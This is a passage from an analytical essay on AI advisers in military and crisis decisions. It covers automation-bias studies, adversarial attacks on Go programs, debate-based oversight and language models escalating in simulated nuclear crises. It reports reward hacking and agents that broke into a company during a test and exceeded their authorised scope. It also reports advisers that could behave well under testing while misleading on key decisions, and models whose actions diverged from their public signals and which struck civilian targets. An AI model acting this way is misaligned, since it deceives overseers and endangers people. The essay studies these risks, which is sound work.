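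Neither experiment closely resembled combat. Participants weren't in danger, nobody died if they were wrong, and no commander was waiting for an answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it couldn't build a record good enough to make people less careful. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software may see its label first. Overreliance could therefore be more common in a real headquarters. Because participants answered first, the experiments couldn't detect errors of omission.

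### Managers who evaluate and managers who delegate

Unlike the identification of an aircraft, much strategic advice can't be checked against a right answer, so people have to judge its quality. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked 976 managers from the United States and Britain to devise a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste in five years. Some worked without AI and some used GPT-4o, a general chatbot. Others used Aristotle, a purpose-built system whose three AI agents guide the user through forming and testing a theory of how the business would create value.

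Two experts rated each manager's theory before and after, without knowing which group it came from. GPT-4o raised quality by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, compared with working without AI. Aristotle made no clear difference to quality on average, but its users' estimates of their chance of success rose by 3.3 percentage points more than those of managers without AI. For GPT-4o users, the difference was 1.7 points. A system that structures people's thinking can evidently make them more confident in a plan without improving it.

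Of the managers who wrote to the AI, 39 per cent asked only one question. In about 32 per cent of first messages, managers handed over the whole task. By the third message this share had fallen to 19 per cent, while requests to evaluate or refine an idea had risen from 27 to 37 per cent.

Managers with at least ten years' experience more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas, and using it improved the quality of their theories by 0.42 points. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that these managers' confidence also rose, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.012), yet they describe the result as a gain without inflated confidence. Managers with PhDs tended to delegate, and 64 per cent of those using Aristotle asked it only one question. Their estimated chance of success rose by 8.4 percentage points, but the quality of their theories did not clearly improve.

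These subgroups contained only 184 experienced managers and 113 with PhDs, split among three conditions, so the differences between them are suggestive at best. The contrast between evaluating and delegating is plausible, but managers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for criticism may already have been better strategists.

The study also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires. GPT-4o users reported a larger increase in their own automation bias than Aristotle users did, though their theories improved more. Camuffo and colleagues recommend tracking behavior instead, such as how often people revise decisions, how they spend their time and what information they look for.

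### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it doesn't always work. In an experiment where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three measures meant to make people think harder failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The aircraft experiments can't show how much the remedy helps, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

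Another approach is to require people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which this significantly reduced overreliance, though users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Busy officers may try to bypass them.

Both remedies also take time. If an officer needs ten minutes to assess a target herself and two minutes to check a recommendation, assessing 1,000 targets independently takes about 167 hours, compared with 33 for checking the recommendations. The extra time could cancel much of the speed that armed forces buy the software to gain.

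An AI critic could do some of this checking and keep officers thinking, but they would have to check its objections too. If most of the objections are trivial, officers will learn to ignore the critic, as they do an alarm that is often false. A staff should measure how many real faults its critic finds before relying on it.

Showing a confidence level for each recommendation could save time instead. Suppose the software gives 60 recommendations with 95 per cent confidence and 40 with 70 per cent, and both figures are accurate. Fifteen of the 100 will be wrong, and an officer who checks only the less certain 40 will cover 12 of those errors. If the figures are unrelated to accuracy, checking 40 recommendations will cover only about six. Confidence calculated from a database also doesn't help when the database entry is wrong, as at Minab. The aircraft experiments tested only a general statement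 about the adviser's training, and that statement influenced the cadets but not people who already distrusted AI.

Harvard researchers Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos built a system that adapts its assistance to the user, according to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school. The system chooses whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, based on the user's skill, how much she enjoys analytical thinking and how confident the AI is. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same approach, in which the system learns from past results which sequence of assistance leads to the most correct decisions, or to the most learning.

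In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. Those who received assistance optimised for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the human-AI team beat both the human alone and the AI alone. But the system needs many past decisions with known right answers, which are rare in strategy, and it slows people down whenever it withholds an answer.

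Training takes time before a crisis rather than during one. Kahn thinks armed forces are well placed to provide it because they control how their members train and use equipment. In the nine-country results, however, people with a little AI background switched more often than those with almost none. If the background caused the difference, a one-day introduction to AI could increase overreliance. West Point's much longer education may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, but they were no better at accepting right advice.

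On underreliance, Camuffo and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and others in which people became much more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations slightly. These adjustments may introduce some errors, but they can do less harm than rejecting good advice altogether.

Armed forces could also plant errors among the recommendations, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This would keep officers alert and show how well they catch mistakes. Accurate software makes too few real errors to measure this. By adding 50 errors to 1,000 recommendations, an army could estimate an officer's detection rate to within about 14 percentage points, with roughly 5 per cent more checking.

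The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove any that an officer missed before they became orders. Officers who didn't know which errors were planted might also start to distrust the software. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy suggests that planting errors could reduce automation bias, but it isn't a direct test of the method.

An army that can't slow every decision could require officers to decide before seeing the AI's advice only for strikes that might cause irreversible harm and for a random sample of other decisions. If officers couldn't tell in advance which routine cases were in the sample, they would have to stay ready to make their own assessment.

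## How to check advice whose reasons are hidden

An officer who assesses a target before seeing the software's answer still has to decide what to do if that answer differs from her own. Knowing the software's reasons would help, but often no one can tell why it gave that answer. This opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four kinds of opacity

The simplest cause is secrecy. A supplier may refuse to disclose what data it used, or a government may classify the details. A contract or law can fix this, at least for inspectors. Another cause is that the officer lacks the expertise to follow the documents, even when they are available. She can take a course or ask a specialist. Wood and Rebera point out that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system.

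Even a neural network's developers can't trace how it produces a particular answer, because its behaviour comes from a huge quantity of numbers adjusted during training. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone could finish reviewing the old version.

Finally, the user may be unable to assess the reasoning even if she can read every step. AlphaZero's odd bishop move made sense because of a queen sacrifice four moves later. A club player could follow those moves on a board and still be unable to tell whether they were sound.

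Disclosure, training and research can reduce the other kinds of opacity, but this one grows as systems improve. Suppose 10 of a planning system's 100 recommendations are wrong, and another 2 are right but so unusual that a good officer thinks they are wrong. If she also spots every real error, she rejects 12 recommendations, 10 of them correctly, and her veto raises accuracy from 90 per cent to 98. Now suppose a better system makes only 2 errors in 100 but gives 10 recommendations that are right but equally unusual. She again rejects 12, but only 2 of them correctly, so her veto lowers accuracy from 98 per cent to 90. She is equally skilled in both cases, but with the better system, the fact that advice looks wrong to her is a poor reason to reject it.

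### Checking a result without understanding it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Similarly, if a mathematical proof is written out in enough detail, a simple program can check that each line follows from earlier ones. The program doesn't need any information about how the proof was found, so it can check a proof from an opaque machine as well as one from a person.

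Military and political advice varies a lot in how far anyone can do this.

| Advice | Check before acting | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A supply schedule | Add up the fuel, vehicles and driving times | See whether the supplies arrived |
| "This building is a barracks" | Compare recent images and independent reports | Inspect the site, perhaps too late |
| "The enemy has an 80 per cent chance of retreating" | Look at the system's record on similar forecasts | Compare many forecasts with events |
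| A five-year strategy to deter a rival | Test some assumptions and look for contradictions | Wait years, without learning what another strategy would have done |

Wood and Rebera give an example of advice that is easy to check. An opaque system flags a man as a threat, but a guard looks at the video and sees that he is unarmed. She doesn't need to know why the system was wrong, because the video is separate evidence and she has time to look at it.

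A staff can check only some parts of the harder kinds of advice. In the Pacific wargame that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, simple arithmetic on ships and ammunition would have exposed the flaw in the AI's plan before play began. But a recommendation to threaten a rival may depend on claims that the rival has ammunition for only thirty days and that it will back down. Intelligence officers can investigate the ammunition supply, but they mostly can't check whether the rival will back down.

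### What explanations do

Since many results are hard to check, developers often have the system explain its advice. Explanations make people accept more advice, but they may accept more wrong advice too, as Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 with older AI systems.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with language models. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them eight questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

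| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People were more willing to accept an answer when they saw an argument for it, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they saw arguments for and against it, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share they accepted, from 54 to 47 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also call the model's written reasoning persuasive rather than informative. That seems too harsh, because in their own results people who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones.

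Other experiments also suggest that explanations, like one-sided arguments, don't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They didn't help people override wrong advice, which people did 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some people chose correctly and then received wrong advice. Among those with no experience of AI, 73.3 per cent switched to the wrong answer when the advice came with a written explanation.

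Sources seem to work better than arguments. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. This makes sense, because people can check a source, but an argument from the same system is mostly another claim to believe. Feedback may also help, since in the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations were associated with better teamwork only where people learned whether they had been right.

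An explanation may also have little to do with what produced the answer. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, but these may not accurately show how the model got there. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which models left out things that had influenced their answers, or reached right answers through steps that made no sense. Participants couldn't tell from reading an explanation whether it reflected how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the actual reasoning as the least helpful for understanding this, and the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards, as the most helpful.

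Users of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Developers can see more, and in 2026 they and outside evaluators still read it for signs of misconduct. The reasoning is useful evidence when it reveals a problem, but much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when it looks innocent.

### How superhuman Go programs lose to bad players

A long record of success is a weak substitute for an explanation, because a system that usually wins can still fail against an opponent trained to beat it. Go programs have an outstanding record against people, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, with KataGo set to play at a superhuman level. The opponent lost to amateurs, so it did not win by being better at Go.

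An attacking program trained against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo to find whatever made it blunder. It found that KataGo badly misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring. The opponent slowly surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere, apparently without detecting the threat until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs with it. More search time didn't solve the problem. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games to the attacking program when it examined ten million positions per move.

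*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version resisted the original opponent, but newly trained opponents beat it, one of them with a completely different trick. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against what it found. A new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the final version, using less than 5 per cent of the computing that the defence had used. Finally, the researchers built a program on another type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

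Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that practises only against itself meets few opponents who would punish its strangest mistakes. People find the ring attack easy to understand and defend against, so an amateur helping KataGo might have saved some of these games. In such cases, a much weaker human partner could still be valuable, provided she had been told what to watch for.

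KataGo is also an open program that anyone can download and study, so secrecy had nothing to do with the weakness staying hidden.

Rare failures in a military AI adviser are dangerous because an enemy can choose the situations the adviser faces. A planning system that makes a disastrous recommendation in one situation out of 1,000 will look excellent in ordinary tests. An enemy with a copy can run it privately until he finds that situation, then try to create it on the battlefield. To develop their attack on KataGo, Wang and colleagues had to run the program on positions of their choice, but they did not need to see its internal workings. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, so an enemy might not need a copy of the exact system he wants to defeat.

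An adversary may also be able to exploit a planner by taking options away. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports experiments with programs that learned small card games and other simple games by self-play. Removing carefully chosen actions hurt the programs much more than removing actions at random, and within one family of card games the difference grew with the size of the game. These programs were far weaker than KataGo, but an adversary might try something similar by blowing up the one bridge that a planner's good plans depend on.

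Such attacks are harder in war in some ways, because an enemy can't arrange tanks and weather as freely as stones on a Go board and may get only one attempt. Enemies exploit the weaknesses of human generals too, but those vary from one general to another, whereas every headquarters that uses the same software has the same weakness.

### Advisers with other aims

So far we have assumed that the adviser is trying to do its task and sometimes fails, but it could also be pursuing a different goal. A supplier might tune it to recommend the supplier's own weapons, or an enemy might tamper with its training data. Training can also produce the wrong goal by accident, when it rewards something that only resembles good advice.

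In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. As training continued, the rewards kept rising but the share of correct answers began to fall, because the model was learning to convince the judge. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers. A military staff that trains its software on which plans the commander approves has no list of correct answers, and might mistake a rising approval rate for progress.

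AI agents also went beyond their authority at the leading laboratories in 2026. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of a later model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

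An adviser whose aims differ from the commander's is harder to detect than an inaccurate one. An inaccurate adviser makes mistakes in routine cases, where staff can find them. An adviser with different aims could give excellent advice on a thousand supply schedules and use a persuasive explanation to mislead the commander only on the decision that affects those aims.

### Two advisers and a judge

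In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They reasoned that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one, so a judge who couldn't solve the problem herself could still recognise which side's lie had been exposed.

Suppose two advisers disagree about the total of 1,000 entries in a fuel ledger, and the judge has time to check only one entry. She asks each adviser for the subtotal of each half. They must disagree about at least one half, so she splits that half and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry, which she can look up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal versions of this idea, which guarantee that a few human judgements are enough to catch a wrong claim. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that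 the advisers cooperate to find such a point instead of each trying to win.

Most strategic disagreements won't narrow this way to a fact the judge can check. If two advisers disagree about whether a rival leader will back down, they may trace the dispute to how much he fears losing power at home, which the judge can't look up.

Experiments with people provide some evidence that debate helps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among those who instead questioned a single AI, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

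That probably makes debate look better than it is, because the debate group started ten points lower. It finished nine points ahead but still got more than four in ten questions wrong, compared with five in ten for guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

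Armed forces that are short of reviewers may want a weaker, well-understood AI to do the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

Human and AI judges both respond to style as well as substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people towards whichever side used it, right or wrong. When Kenton and colleagues added an AI critic to their mathematics training, the critic at first won nearly every time by writing at great length. Once they limited its criticisms to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. The limit helped, but the researchers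 could tell that the unlimited critic was fooling the judge only because every problem had one right answer to check against.

Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research on four kinds of game, including wargames. Debate did best of the methods tested, but all of them succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

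Two advisers can also miss the same error. If both had read that the school at Minab was a military site, they could have argued about which missile to use without questioning the target. A staff could reduce this risk by using different models and giving one of them separate sources, though the staff would then have two systems to test.

### Judging by the record

A staff could judge the adviser by its results alone, as people often judge one another. Wood (2026) observes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that humans are opaque too, and that people can trust a colleague without seeing how she thinks.

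For frequent decisions with quick results, this is probably the best method available, but it is much weaker for rare disasters. A system with a true serious-error rate of 1 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 realistic tests without a serious error (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean record of that length rules out only rates much above 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean tests. A new version of the model may require repeating all the tests.

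The tests also have to include people trying to make the system fail. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not show what a hostile opponent could do. Even hostile testing may miss an AI adviser that has an aim its users don't share, if it can tell a test from a real decision and behaves well during tests.

### Handlers instead of users

Wood thinks people should treat opaque military systems somewhat as soldiers treat combat dogs. A dog's handler can't explain what goes on in its brain, but she knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity is a better basis for trust than transparency. A pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

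In his proposal, handlers would work with a system from its training onwards. They would see what data it learns from and which mistakes it makes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and could halt a strike that seemed too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help the technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. They would be accountable for the results, as a dog's handler is.

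Wood acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. An error in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a frightened dog is a problem with only one animal. People can also become too attached to their machines, and he cites a report of a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. He admits that his account is only a sketch and that research on real teams would have to show when explanations improve a handler's instincts and when they weaken them.

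The proposal suits a drone or a targeting system better than a strategic adviser. A dog's handler sees hundreds of searches and learns at once how each one went. An officer who works with an adviser on war and peace gets hardly any such feedback, so she may be confident in a gut feeling that is worthless. Armies also buy general language models that companies have already trained for millions of other customers, so the handler can join only at the testing stage. Unlike a dog, an adviser can also argue, and if it argues better than the officer does, it could change her instincts as well as her decision.

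It would be reasonable to hold the handler responsible for using the system in conditions where she had seen it fail. But Go professionals had trained with superhuman programs for about five years before Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, so it would be harsh to blame her for missing a weakness of that kind.

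## AI advice to leaders in a crisis

A targeting officer handles hundreds of cases, but a president or prime minister may face only one crisis in office that could lead to a major war, so there is almost no record for judging an AI adviser on such decisions. The opponent is also watching what the leader does. If the leader puts bombers on alert as a precaution, the opponent has to decide whether this is a bluff, a defensive measure or preparation for an attack. The leader's ministers may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether an ally's territory is worth a war. Nobody above the leader can cancel a bad order in time, because parliaments, courts and voters mostly act after the crisis is over.

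Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models may still shape the assessments and options leaders see (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). In most research on such advice, the models play through simulated crises without human players.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

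Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models couldn't see. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the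 gap between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

The models often acted differently from what they had signalled. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time at middle levels. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. The models also reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate, while GPT-5.2 tended to overestimate its opponents' restraint.

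In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the count seems to include threats to destroy cities, which rank higher than a limited strike although nobody fires a weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war.

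Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession or withdrawal, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines made a large difference to who won. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

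| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward when it had no deadline, even while it was losing, but it typically went as far as threatening cities when it had one. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, it showed restraint for most of the game, then on turn 19 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule turned these strikes into an all-out attack. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have considered it a cautious adviser.

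### Objections to the tournament

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. For both Claude and GPT-5.2, a difference in win rates as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The two results also aren't independent, because three of GPT-5.2's wins under a deadline were Claude's losses.

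The scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders, and "all options must be considered". Payne says he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The models may have been responding to the threat of destruction as much as to the deadline.

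The scoring rule also rewarded aggression. In a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, so the balance must have moved by almost nine points in at most two turns. Few real threats achieve so much so quickly. The models could see which actions gained territory, though not the values assigned to them. The scenarios without deadlines also warned that looking weak would encourage other challengers or drive allies away, which may help explain why no model made concessions. But the rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline rather than escalate as far as its opponents did.

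Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. Including them was reasonable, since real crises have accidents too, but they make two of the three all-out wars weak evidence of what a model would recommend. The models are also out of date. Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4 several times since releasing it in May 2025.

An article in War on the Rocks objects that such studies offer little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control. That is a good reason not to use the tournament to forecast how a war would go, but a weaker reason not to use it to judge AI advisers, because a leader would want to know that the same model may be passive or ruthless depending on how her staff describe the crisis.

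### Other tests of models in crises

Researchers found similar behaviour in much older models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes all five as prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, with no predictable pattern.

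*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how more than 100 national security experts and language models simulating them responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed considerably with the details of the scenario. This is one of the few studies to compare models with experts, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

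*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines which targets AI models attack once fighting starts. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all sometimes chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military use also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

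Newer models look less aggressive when they only have to answer questions. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. These models had no opponent to beat or territory to win, so competing in a game probably caused some of the nuclear use in Payne's study. It is hard to tell how much, because the two studies also used different versions of the models.

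The models in this study were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in varying order, they gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wants a model to recommend a nuclear threat could therefore ask repeatedly and show the president only that answer. If the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, the official has a 67 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

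The share of nuclear options also varied with the country being advised. Across all models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because some countries' actual policies rely more on nuclear threats than others'. They also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether a group of experts would have been more consistent.

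The language a model uses can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. In a further test, the question stayed in English, but the prompt also specified which language the model should reason in. The model recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

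Five of the other models launched in most runs, regardless of language. The game strongly encouraged launching, since the prompt said the country's leaders expected to win and launching guaranteed victory. But sound advice shouldn't depend on the language a model reasons in. Two allies using the same model in different languages could receive different advice about the same crisis without knowing why.

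Nobody has established why AI models escalate conflicts. League and Dawson (2026) make this point in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after running a wargame in which AI players fought over a border between two nuclear powers. Training data, safety training, the prompt and the game's rules could all contribute. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that long games between AI systems are too complex for researchers to isolate simple causes, so it varies a few details of a short text about a military intervention instead.

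### Experiments in which people decide

Governments say they want people to hear an AI system's advice and then decide for themselves, but few experiments test this arrangement in a crisis. In *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), a human committee and GPT-4 separately managed the same crisis over Taiwan. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, military diplomats from NATO countries played against an AI opponent rather than with an AI adviser.

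Other recent experiments involve advice but concern different decisions. Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) played city managers who made forecasts with help from AI systems or a human expert. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a realistic copy of a military targeting system. The Cato Institute describes survey experiments on how American national security practitioners respond to AI use by their own side and by rivals.

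The closest evidence may be Wilcox and Metcalf's exercise in which students toned down a model's advice on China, but it involved only one class.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) calls for experimental wargames about AI advice in nuclear crises. A good experiment would give the same crisis to many teams and let only some of them consult a model. To reliably detect a fall from 30 to 15 per cent in the share of teams that make nuclear threats, researchers would need about 120 teams in each group. Few governments would lend that many senior officials, so the participants will mostly be students and retired officers.

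### AI advisers on both sides

When both governments use AI, each may react more quickly to the other. The danger depends partly on how strongly they react. If each move is 10 per cent less severe than the last, the crisis shrinks to about a third of its original severity after ten moves (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If each move is 10 per cent more severe, the crisis grows to about 2.6 times its original severity. Faster staff work speeds up both processes. But if a move takes an hour instead of a day, people have about ten hours instead of ten days to notice that the crisis is getting worse before it has grown that much.

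Leaders in a crisis can change their minds when they have time to deliberate. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and several of his advisers first leaned towards air strikes on the Soviet missiles. They debated in secret for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down and see the situation as their opponents do, so an AI adviser's speed and lack of emotion can be weaknesses. If Kennedy had believed that Soviet software could plan an attack in minutes, he might have felt unable to wait a week.

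If both sides use similar models, they may make the same error at the same time. For example, each might mistake the other's defensive preparations for an attack. Payne's games suggest that the result depends on the model. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear escalation by turn 4 and finished by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond mentioning nuclear weapons as an option. This is weak evidence, because each pair played only one game and the scenarios differed.

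AI also makes it harder to know what an opponent's move means. Say a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival plans to attack. A rival planning an attack would put its missiles on alert 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful one 10 per cent of the time. If the missiles go on alert, the chance that he plans to attack rises to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent

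If the rival's new software recommends precautionary alerts so often that he would order one 30 per cent of the time even with peaceful intentions, the correct figure is only 25 per cent. A government that doesn't know about the software will still believe it is 50 per cent.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* finds that poor intelligence about a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only once the two states are already fighting below the nuclear level. Before fighting starts, a government may have time to ask what an alert meant.

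Some governments might deliberately let a computer carry out a threat without human control. War on the Rocks describes how a state could attack a neighbour and threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who intervened. Other states might doubt that a leader would carry out such a suicidal threat, but find it more believable if a computer would do it automatically. The threat might then deter them, but nobody could call off the retaliation if the computer misidentified something harmless as an intervention.

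### The case for AI advice

Leaders also misjudge crises without AI advice. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, argues that misperception and rigid assumptions have brought nuclear powers close to catastrophe, as in the Cuban missile crisis. American officials didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Without evidence, no adviser could have told Kennedy about these weapons, but a good one might have asked what would happen if they were there.

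Testing assumptions like this may be the most useful thing an AI adviser can do. A leader could ask it to list everything that must be true for a plan to work, or to describe how an alert would look to the rival's leaders. Its answers can help even if it is wrong about the rival, because her intelligence staff can check some of what it raises. She can also do this before a crisis, when mistakes do less harm and there is time to check the answers.

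AI might also help people reach agreements. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. In a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, groups of British people discussed divisive policy questions, and an AI system and human mediators each wrote statements meant to express the group's common ground. Participants preferred the AI's statements 56 per cent of the time. Negotiations between states may go differently, because states have armies and secrets and these groups did not.

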